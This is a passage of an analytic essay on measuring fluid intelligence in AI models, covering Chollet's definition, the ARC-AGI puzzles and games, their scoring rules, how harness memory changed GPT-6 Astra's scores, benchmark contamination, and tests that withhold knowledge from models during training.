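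Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. The point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on a third point, −0.1, which turns out to be true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have classified the third correctly. Chollet concludes that a learner that must handle unexpected cases has to keep information that has not been useful so far.

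Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every result. Chollet meant it as a guide for designing tests and did not claim it was the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts such efficiency as a manifestation of intelligence. That is enough for a test of fluid intelligence, which is a narrower idea.

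Chollet also rejected the threshold view four years before Ruthenis defended it, writing that general intelligence "is not a binary property which a system either possesses or lacks". He compared it to physical fitness. Fit people tend to be good at running, swimming and sit-ups alike, but the human body is useless on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points, but when asked for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. This counts against Ruthenis's belief that people can model anything, but it doesn't refute a threshold in the underlying mechanism, because defining intelligence by efficiency makes it a matter of degree from the start.

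Chollet also separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it produces. In his example, the algorithm that trains a game-playing network is the intelligent system, and the finished network is only its output. A language model with fixed weights looks like an output too, which fits Eli's suggestion that something like fluid intelligence might be in the training process. But a finished model can still learn in context, so it makes sense to test it as a learner too.

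### How the puzzles work

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a post by an IT services company, describes the format. Each task uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Two to six pairs of grids usually show an input and the correct output, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. People see coloured squares, while language models usually receive the grid as digits. This small invented task has the same form, with 0 as the background:

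```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
2 2 0 0    3 3 0 0     0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0     0 8 8 8
2 2 0 3 →  3 3 0 0     4 0 0 1 →  0 0 0 4     0 0 0 8 →  ?
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0     0 0 1 1    0 0 4 4     5 0 0 0
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0     0 0 0 1    0 0 0 4     5 0 0 0
```

In both examples, the larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one. The first example would also fit a rule in which the shape on the left takes the colour of the shape on the right, which disappears, but in the second example the shape on the right remains. In the test, the four 8s should therefore become 5s, and the column of 5s should disappear.

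A program that looked for a single stray cell and copied its colour would also fit both examples, but it would fail the test, where the smaller shape has two cells. A solver that reads digits might choose a rule that would not occur to someone looking at coloured squares, in which the shape with the lower number takes the higher number. This rule also fits both examples, but in the test it would turn the 5s into 8s and delete the larger shape.

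Chollet wanted the puzzles to depend only on core knowledge, a small set of assumptions that people are born with, according to one theory in developmental psychology. It covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. To solve the task above, a solver has to see touching cells as an object and compare two sizes. He excluded language, learned symbols such as arrows, and tasks that people may have practised, such as chess. In his formula, core knowledge is supposed to give all solvers the same priors, and the handful of examples limits their experience.

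ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, publishes some tasks for practice and keeps others hidden for official scores. A solver gets two attempts at each test grid, which helps when the examples allow more than one reading, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but more often combines several rules or makes a rule depend on its context. ARC Prize tried these tasks on members of the public and kept those that at least two people solved within two attempts. This shows that some people can solve each task, which is a much weaker claim than that the average person could solve them all.

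ARC Prize also reports how much a system spends on each task. This is useful to know, but efficiency in Chollet's formula concerns information, not money. He mentioned computation, time and energy only as possible additions. A system could answer cheaply because it had already practised on millions of similar grids, and that practice would lower its score under the formula.

The puzzles match the formula only loosely in other ways too. If the shortest program that fits the example pairs also solves the test, the task has zero generalization difficulty and adds nothing to the total, though people would still call it a puzzle. Chollet also wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. A model trained on much of the internet has far more than core knowledge, and some of what it has learned may be about these puzzles. Applied strictly,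 this rule would exclude most of the systems now tested.

### Fresh variants of fixed rules

Each ARC-AGI task usually tests its rule on only one or two grids, so a solver might get the right answer from a shortcut that happens to work there. *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DRE-Bench, a test designed to catch such shortcuts. It has 36 ARC-style tasks, each with many versions that share a rule. For example, a rule might move a shape to the left, with the distance varying from 1 to 30 cells. For every task, people wrote one program that generates input grids and another that computes the correct outputs. The full set has more than 3,000 cases.

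The tasks come in four levels, taken from a psychological theory of what makes such problems hard:

- Attribute tasks are about size, number and shape.
- Spatial tasks involve moving, rotating or mirroring objects.
- Sequential tasks require sorting, grouping into categories or planning several steps.
- Conceptual tasks use ideas from physics, such as gravity, the reflection of light and expansion.

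These are the percentages of puzzles that some of the models got exactly right, averaged over three runs. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B are the same size, but only QwQ is a reasoning model.

| Model | Attribute | Spatial | Sequential | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35% | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 65% | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 45% | 23% | 22% | 11% |
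| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 63% | 36% | 1% |
| o1 | 62% | 59% | 29% | 3% |

Most models could handle only the simplest planning tasks and began to fail when a plan needed two steps. OpenAI's o1 spent longer on the harder ones, but the extra time did not make up for the difficulty. The models did even worse on sorting, where o1 scored 11% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0%. On the physics tasks, they failed even the easiest versions, except that o3-mini solved 32% of those on mechanics. Yang and colleagues conclude that models do not really grasp the rules if their accuracy falls as the same rule becomes harder to apply.

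The four levels are less orderly than this suggests. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79% of the second-level tasks about moving objects but only 8% of the first-level tasks about shape. o1 solved 93% of the rotations and 7% of the reflections, though both are single, familiar operations. The fourth level is also a doubtful measure of fluid intelligence, because it is designed to require knowledge of physics as well as reasoning. A model that failed there may have lacked the physics concept, the reasoning or both.

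Some of the differences probably come from how the models take in a grid. Claude 3.7 was right 82% of the time when the rule moved objects up and 95% when it moved them down, but only 48% for left and 44% for right. A person who understands one of these rules understands all four. o1-mini had the opposite pattern, with 15% for up, 34% for down and more than 50% for left and right, which conflicts with Yang and colleagues' interpretation that models generally handle vertical movement better. Showing GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 pictures of the grids did not consistently improve their results.

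The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores tell us little about what models can do now. The method is still useful, because a model can't memorise answers to grids that a program has just generated. But a model can be trained on the rules, just as it can be trained on base 9, and there are only 36 tasks. DRE-Bench is therefore better for testing whether a model's grasp of a rule is reliable than for testing whether it can find a new one.

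### What makes the puzzles hard for a model

A wrong answer grid doesn't show which step the model got wrong. In *Understanding LLMs’ Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments on ARC tasks to look for the causes of failure. Yang and colleagues describe part of this approach as testing models separately on elementary operations. Models did poorly even on some of these. Wu and colleagues identify three main limitations: models have trouble combining skills, are unfamiliar with abstract input formats, and produce their answers from left to right.

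The invented task above shows how each of these could matter. A solver has to compare two sizes, copy a colour and delete a shape, and a model that can do each of these alone may still fail to combine them on one grid. It also has to treat the digits as labels and recognise that a cell's neighbours include the ones above and below it, which may be far away in a line of text. And a model that writes the output cell by cell has to produce the top row before it reaches the bottom one, while a person can fill in the easy parts first and go back.

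Only the first of these is clearly a limit on reasoning. The second could disappear with practice, since a model that has seen enough grids will know how to read them. Reasoning models can get around the third by working out the whole answer and checking it in their chain of thought before they write the final grid. So puzzle scores may rise because models have become better at finding rules, or because they have become better at reading and writing grids.

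### How much practice with the format can do

ARC Prize has found evidence of such familiarity. In some reasoning traces, a model used the puzzles' usual colour names (3 is green, for example) although its input contained only numbers. The model must have learned this convention in training, so its training data very probably included ARC puzzles or material about them.

This doesn't mean that the answers were in its training data. The fact that 3 is green would not reveal which shape to recolour, and ARC Prize's hidden tasks have rules of their own. But a model that recognises the digits as colours can immediately discard every rule that depends on arithmetic with the labels, including the rule about lower and higher numbers in the invented task. Like a person who has practised matrix puzzles, it may also have learned which kinds of rule to try first, such as those about objects, symmetry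 and counting.

Cognizant's small model gives some idea of how well a model can do on these puzzles through practice alone. It is a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch only on ARC-related data, with no ordinary text. Its vocabulary had only 14 tokens, ten for the colours and four for structure, such as the start of a new row. On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, one of its two best answers was correct for about 76% of the tasks. Training it and producing the answers took a little over four hours on a single high-end graphics chip.

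Much of the design addresses the limitations that Wu and colleagues describe. Each cell came with coordinates for its row, column and grid, so the model did not have to reconstruct the layout from a string. The model also learned to predict several cells ahead. Predicting four tokens at a time instead of one raised its score from about 70% to 76%.

The training set included recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged copies of the puzzles. At test time, the system attempted each task in several such versions, converted the candidate answers back to the original form and compared them. Simple checks then removed candidates that broke a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio of input size to output size.

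This is strong evidence that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require broad intelligence. The model can only fill in grids, yet it reached a score that Cognizant compares to those of models with billions of parameters or more. The result also gives some support to the substitution view, at least within one narrow kind of problem, because intensive practice replaced general ability.

The model's training data included the example pairs of the tasks in the evaluation. By the time the model answered, gradient descent had already adjusted its weights to those examples and to many altered copies of them. Each task still had its own rule, and Cognizant did not train the model on the test outputs that determined its score, so the model had to apply a rule to a new grid. This gives defenders of the test a reasonable argument, though a weaker one than if the rules had been entirely new to the model.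 In Chollet's terms, the training run was the intelligent system, and it used far more experience than a person who looks at three pairs of grids for a minute.

The same approach solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and eight models together solved about 22%, compared with about 80% on ARC-AGI-1. Both versions use the same grids and colours, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain the drop. The rules must be harder to learn by practice, perhaps because they combine more steps. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore better evidence of fluid reasoning than a high score on ARC-AGI-1, though large developers can generate far more practice material than Cognizant used.

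These are Cognizant's own results on public tasks, and they show what is possible, not what any particular language model does. A large model could reach 76% through the same kind of practice or by working out each rule afresh. Researchers could test which by giving it puzzles with the same rules in a format it has not seen before, such as beads on a string or rows of invented words. If the model had learned only the original format, its score should drop sharply, while people's scores would probably fall much less.

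### Hidden questions in other tests

Contamination is a bigger problem in most other tests of language models, because many of their questions are public. Faulty questions also make the scores harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of widely used tests in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in one set of mathematics questions to 42% in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A near-perfect score on a test with many mistakes in its answer key would be suspicious, because a model could match those mistakes most easily if it had already seen the answers.

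One remedy is to keep the questions or answers private. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines several tests into its Intelligence Index. Version 4.2, announced on 4 September 2026, raised the share of the index based on private material from 20% to 40%, to make the results harder for AI companies to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5.0, released in late October, raised the share to 60%.

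According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 of the index and 12 points behind on version 5. The 12-point figure understates the gap, because it is based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was not yet available to download. The best open-weight model already released scored 32 points, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The report attributes the change to the private questions, which removed the part of the scores that came from optimising for public ones.

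That may be partly right, but the questions also became harder. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0 added three tests, dropped four, replaced a set of physics problems with its 40 hardest, and changed how the tests are weighted. Weaker models usually lose more than stronger ones when a test gets harder, so the gap could have widened without any contamination.

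The individual results also fit poorly with the contamination explanation. IT之家 highlights two tests with especially large gaps. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Neither test is part of the private 60%. Both were new to the index, so companies may have had little time to prepare for them, but the tests' greater difficulty explains the gaps at least as well.

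A fairer comparison would give the same model public and private questions that are equally hard for people. If it solved 80% of the public ones and 60% of the private ones, most of the difference would probably be due to contamination. Artificial Analysis changed too much at once for its index to be used this way. ARC Prize could come closer, because its public and hidden tasks have the same format. But the comparison would detect only familiarity with particular tasks. A model that had learned the format, the colour names and the usual kinds of rule would do better on both sets, so the difference between them would not reveal that learning.

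## Games whose rules must be discovered

Keeping puzzles private stops a model from seeing them in advance, but developers can still train it on others of the same kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version of its test, describes an easy way to do this. A developer has a model invent new puzzles and solve them, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After many rounds, the developer may have millions of practice puzzles, and few of the private ones will differ much from all of them. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it.

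Static puzzles also leave out much of what people do when they face something new. According to AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 talk by Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, such a puzzle comes with all the information needed to solve it. Outside a test, people usually have to find the information themselves, and often have to decide what they are trying to achieve. ARC Prize therefore switched to games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game works, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report written while the games were still in development, also listed memory among the abilities they would require.

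### What a player has to work out

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. ARC Prize has published 25 of them, uses 55 hidden ones to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its prize competition. Each game has several levels, and the public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The grid changes only when the player acts, by pressing one of a few keys, undoing a move or clicking on a cell.

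The designers wanted the games, like the earlier puzzles, to require only core knowledge. They also tried to make all the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

In a public game called cd82, the screen shows a container, some paint and a pattern in the top left corner. A new player has to find out what the keys do by trying them. One key rotates the container and another applies paint. After using both a few times, the player may notice that the direction the container faces determines which side takes the new colour. The pattern in the corner could be decoration or a target. The player can test whether it is a target by turning and painting the container until the result matches the pattern. If the level then ends, the pattern was the target, and the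 next level will need the same knowledge in a harder combination.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 found the rotation by its fourth action and the paint by its sixth. These were the facts it needed, but it never connected them with the pattern in the corner and scored 0% on the game.

### How the score treats wasted actions

For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions it took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

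level score = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]².

Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time without penalty. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. Unfinished levels score zero. The game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by completing the others in very few actions. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

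A model that finishes every level but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns (1/2)² = 25% on each level, so its final score is 25% whatever the weights. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores higher, with (1 + 2 + 3)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 40%, even though it never finishes the game.

| Actions compared with the baseline | Score for the level |
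|---|---|
| Equal | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| 3 times as many | 11% |
| 5 times as many | 4% |

ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level. A player who finished every level within that limit would score at least 4%, so a score close to zero means that the model is failing to finish levels.

ARC Prize squared the ratio to discourage trial and error. In a 2025 preview competition, the two best entries searched through as many actions as they could for a winning combination. The winner, which scored 12.58%, was a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen.

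Counting actions comes closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than counting dollars spent does, because each action gives the player a little more experience of the game. But the count leaves out any practice on similar games before the test.

### How people did

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Its paper reports that 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published with the data, reports 458 participants. Participants had no instructions and one attempt at each game. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, with up to 30 minutes per game, and participants were paid $115 to $140 plus $5 for each game they solved. Half of the successful attempts took about eight minutes or less.

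Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, the common claim that humans solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't describe a typical person.

The baseline is also more demanding than it sounds, because it leaves out anyone who gave up. ARC Prize ranks the people who completed a level by the number of actions they took and uses the median, such as the third of five. The baseline for a difficult level therefore comes from people who were good at that game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that the first version of the baseline was even more demanding, because it used the second-best of the ten players.

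OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but any reasonable estimate would be well below 100%, because people lose points for slow play and unfinished levels too. The average on the hidden games is less clear. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes them as much harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy says the public games are harder than the hidden set it uses for commercial models.

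### How models failed

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. To find out why, ARC Prize later examined 160 replays of games played by GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). AI coding assistants compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

The most common failure, as in cd82, was that a model identified what an action did but not how it could help. Models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about sand and another game, ls20, as the arcade game Breakout, and wasted actions on theories based on those comparisons. Models have similar trouble with base 9 arithmetic, where well-practised knowledge of base 10 interferes with using the new rule.

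Models sometimes finished a level without understanding it. In a game called ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions with the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept a version of this theory and never recovered. ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle too early on a wrong explanation, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one and then moved on to others. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

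These examples look like failures of reasoning, but models could also have had trouble seeing the games, which they receive as grids of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize disagrees and concludes that the format was not what limited the model it tested, Claude Opus 4.6. In a version of one game, Opus scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University, even though it received the game in the same format both times. ARC Prize's conclusion is too strong, because the harness let the model run programs on its record of the game, and those programs could have done some of the perceiving. In another game, Opus scored 0% with and without the harness.

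OpenAI gave a simpler explanation for its own models' low scores, saying that they kept forgetting. ARC Prize's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see only about the last 40 frames. By comparison, people take about 50 actions to complete the sixth level of one public game.

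OpenAI then tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model on the public games with two changes. The model kept its private reasoning, and the system summarized old messages when space ran out, which OpenAI calls compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much as before. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first. The test conditions therefore caused at least some of the apparent failure to learn from one level to the next.

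### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for managing context. With OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations.

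On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results for both. The model scored 62.7% on the hidden games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show how the scores and costs (to the nearest $100) varied with the amount of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
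|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer actions and ARC Prize pays each time the model chooses one, but every run in the table still cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. Paying one person to play 55 games would cost roughly $1,000 at the rates ARC Prize paid its testers. ARC Prize reports only one run at each setting, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores probably mean little.

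The score of 62.7% could describe a model that finishes everything with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or one that plays some games very well and fails others. The score of 99.9% is less ambiguous. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it used 51.7% fewer per level on average in a run with the Provider Adapter. The score doesn't reflect most of this lead, because a level earns no extra credit once a model uses about 13% fewer actions than the baseline. ARC Prize also observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Opus 4.7 had missed this step in cd82.

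OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The announcement quotes Kamradt as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the test. ARC Prize called the result a step-function change in what leading models can do, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Buntz reports that ARC Prize's reason was that the games are bounded and deterministic, unlike open-ended problems outside the test.

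On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. Older scores are harder to compare, because ARC Prize changed its standard instructions around June 2026 to invite models to carry information forward. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, which would have cost about $40,000, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

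### Whether memory is part of the ability

ARC Prize's original position was that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help with a new task, since people don't. That is a good reason to exclude a harness that contains its designer's strategies for the games. The argument doesn't apply to memory, because people use their own memory when they play. If an examiner erased a person's train of thought after every move, a low score would be poor evidence about the person's fluid intelligence.

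Chollet accepted much of this when OpenAI published its July results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings available to every customer "fair game". He acknowledged that allowing these settings makes comparisons between companies less even. According to The Next Web, any developer can use the features behind Astra's higher score.

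The strongest argument for the Standard harness is that choosing what to remember is a skill. A good note about cd82 would record that the container's direction matters and leave out most of the individual moves. A model that can't write such a note may not have understood the game. Still, people don't have to write down every thought they want to keep, so the Provider Adapter allows a fairer comparison with them. It also better reflects what a model can do in practice, since developers normally supply this kind of memory. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

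Memory can matter more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness. At that setting there is little private reasoning to keep, so much of the improvement probably comes from having a good record of the game. This also makes it difficult to apply Cotton-Barratt's definition of fluid intelligence as the gain from thinking. Raising reasoning effort from none to high added only about 3 points with the Provider Adapter, while raising it from medium to maximum added 24 with the Standard harness. Neither figure measures the full gain from thinking, since a model may also work things out in its visible replies.

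Some harnesses add tools as well as memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%, scored 99.95% when it could save the game's history in files, search them and write programs to analyse them. This is a company's claim about its own product. If it is correct, Opus 5 could already solve nearly all of the games it played, but needed tools that ARC Prize's human testers did without.

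### Practice with this kind of game

Changing the harness cannot show whether a model has practised on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could therefore have trained the model on the skills that the test rewards. ARC Prize attributed the higher score to better reasoning. Both explanations could be true, because practice at exploring games might improve reasoning in general or only in games of this kind.

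Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, gives some evidence of the narrower effect. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, although Anthropic's Fable-class models had reached only about 20% on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre. A model that states the rules before exploring is probably recognising them, so its efficient play is weak evidence of fluid intelligence.

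Similar doubts apply to Astra, which OpenAI released even later. It plays hidden games efficiently, so it can't simply have memorised their solutions, but it may have practised with the kinds of rule that designers tend to use. ARC Prize tries to stay ahead of such practice by releasing a new version of its test about once a year, and TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported plans to continue through a fifth version. Developers could prepare more easily for another set of grid games than for another change of format as large as the move from puzzles to games.

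## Tests that withhold knowledge or invent new subjects

Researchers can leave some knowledge out of a model's training and test whether the model can work it out, instead of releasing new puzzles and games faster than developers can train on similar ones. Ruthenis and one of his critics nearly agreed on such a test in 2023.

### A cutoff date and a list of discoveries

Ruthenis sketches a test in the comments under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. Researchers would train a model on everything humanity knew at some earlier date, then see whether it can replicate the discoveries scientists have made since then. At face value, a model that succeeds can do science and is therefore an AGI.

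He doubted this would work, because no choice of T1 seemed right. If the interval is short, most of the thinking behind each discovery is already in the training data, and the model may only have to combine known ideas. Suppose a discovery needs one insight from physics and some advanced biology. Hardly anyone is an expert in both, so a biologist would probably have to work out the physics from first principles. A model trained on both literatures can connect them directly. The discovery would then be poor evidence of fluid intelligence in the model, even though it would be good evidence of it in the biologist.

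A long interval, such as 1940 to 2020, rules out simple combination, because the later discoveries depend on concepts that nobody had in 1940. But most people couldn't make those discoveries either. A model with weak general intelligence would fail, and Ruthenis thought that any system able to pass would already be an extinction threat. He accepted that some interval between the extremes should work in theory but doubted that anyone could find it.

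The number of years between two ideas is a poor measure of the conceptual distance between them. In 1904 the physicist Hendrik Lorentz published equations for moving bodies that assumed an aether, a medium filling all of space. A year later Albert Einstein reached the same equations without the aether, by changing what physicists meant by space and time. Most of the mathematics already existed, yet few people would call special relativity a routine combination of earlier ideas. Anyone who runs the test therefore has to consider what each discovery required as well as its date.

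Ruthenis's own refinement does this. He would choose an obscure branch of mathematics with few practical uses, so that a model can't pick up its results from general knowledge of the world. The training data would stop at T1, and the tester would guide the model through the later discoveries one at a time. Each step should be small, but together they should be too much for anything short of a superintelligence to work out at once. To reach the end, the model would have to keep its earlier results in its context window and build on them.

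This is a better test, but a long chain magnifies the effect of occasional slips. If two models can't correct their mistakes, one with a 90% chance of getting each step right has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps, while one with a 99% chance at each step has about a 61% chance. The two models might differ more in reliability than in their ability to form new concepts, so it would be fairer to let them check their work and to record how far they get.

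The other weakness is that a guide who knows the answer can easily give it away. A suggestion to "look at what stays the same when you swap these two" may supply the abstraction that the model was supposed to invent. Pavel Panchekha makes a related point in a blog post, arguing that no comprehensible prompt scientists could have written at the time would have led a language model to discover calculus, evolution or special relativity. Much of their work was choosing experiments and creating the framework in which the right question made sense.

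### Removing one field

The participant who accepted that universality is binary but expected smooth progress suggested a different version. Developers would remove everything about one field, such as complexity theory (the study of how much time and memory problems require), then show the model the problems that led people to create the field. Ruthenis agreed that this would be useful. The great advantage of this version is that the model could keep all its other modern knowledge, so it could be as large and capable as any.

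Research on forecasting models supports testing generalisation by withholding a whole field from training, rather than by using test data from after a cutoff date. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) evaluates models that forecast series of measurements, using only data recorded after their training. The models' results varied widely between domains, and neither the regularity nor the randomness of a series explained the pattern. The largest advantage was in the domain that made up most of one model's training data. The paper concludes that a test of generalisation has to hold out whole domains. Language models may differ, but one tested on a new theorem in complexity theory has still been trained on other work in that field.

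It is hard to remove a whole field from training data drawn from the internet. Complexity theory, for example, turns up in cryptography textbooks and programming forums. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) therefore proposes removing knowledge after training. Researchers would make a model unlearn a known result and the prerequisites that lead to it. They would then give the model axioms and basic tools from outside the removed material and ask for a derivation that a proof checker or a hidden set of software tests can verify.

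This proposal requires better unlearning methods than researchers now have, as the paper acknowledges. If a model succeeded, researchers would have to show that no trace of the removed material had helped it. A failure might also be misleading, because unlearning could damage related skills. A model that had lost half of its algebra along with one theorem would be unlikely to rediscover the theorem, however well it reasoned.

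Some researchers instead try to stop a model from using what it knows. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) prompts a modern model to treat everything after a certain year as never learned, but this doesn't change the model's weights, which still hold that knowledge. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) strictly controls which documents a system can look up, but describes the model's existing knowledge as an unsolved problem.

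An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) indicates how serious that threat is. The researchers gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters pairs of competing explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's, and asked it to identify the one that reinterpreted the evidence. One condition used the real terms. The others replaced them with meaningless names, with or without statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. The researchers tested each of the five pairs twelve times in each condition. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

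| Pair | Real terms | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two pairs constructed as controls | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling the episodes, not judging them. The totals fit this conclusion better than the results for individual pairs do. The model was right about relativity every time, even when the episode was disguised. It also did well on the constructed pairs when they were shown with meaningful terms, although it had no historical episode to recall. The terms must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing what each explanation was about. The experiment is small, and it is better evidence that a model's judgement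 depends on familiar words than that the model only remembers history.

### Models trained only on old text

The cleanest way to withhold knowledge is to train a model from scratch on documents from before the cutoff. GPT-1914, a prototype described in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), has 774 million parameters and was trained on 26.5 billion tokens of books published between 1880 and 1914. Training it cost about $1,440. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text up to 1913. The largest model of this kind in the spring of 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented it that April in *Introducing talkie* (2026).

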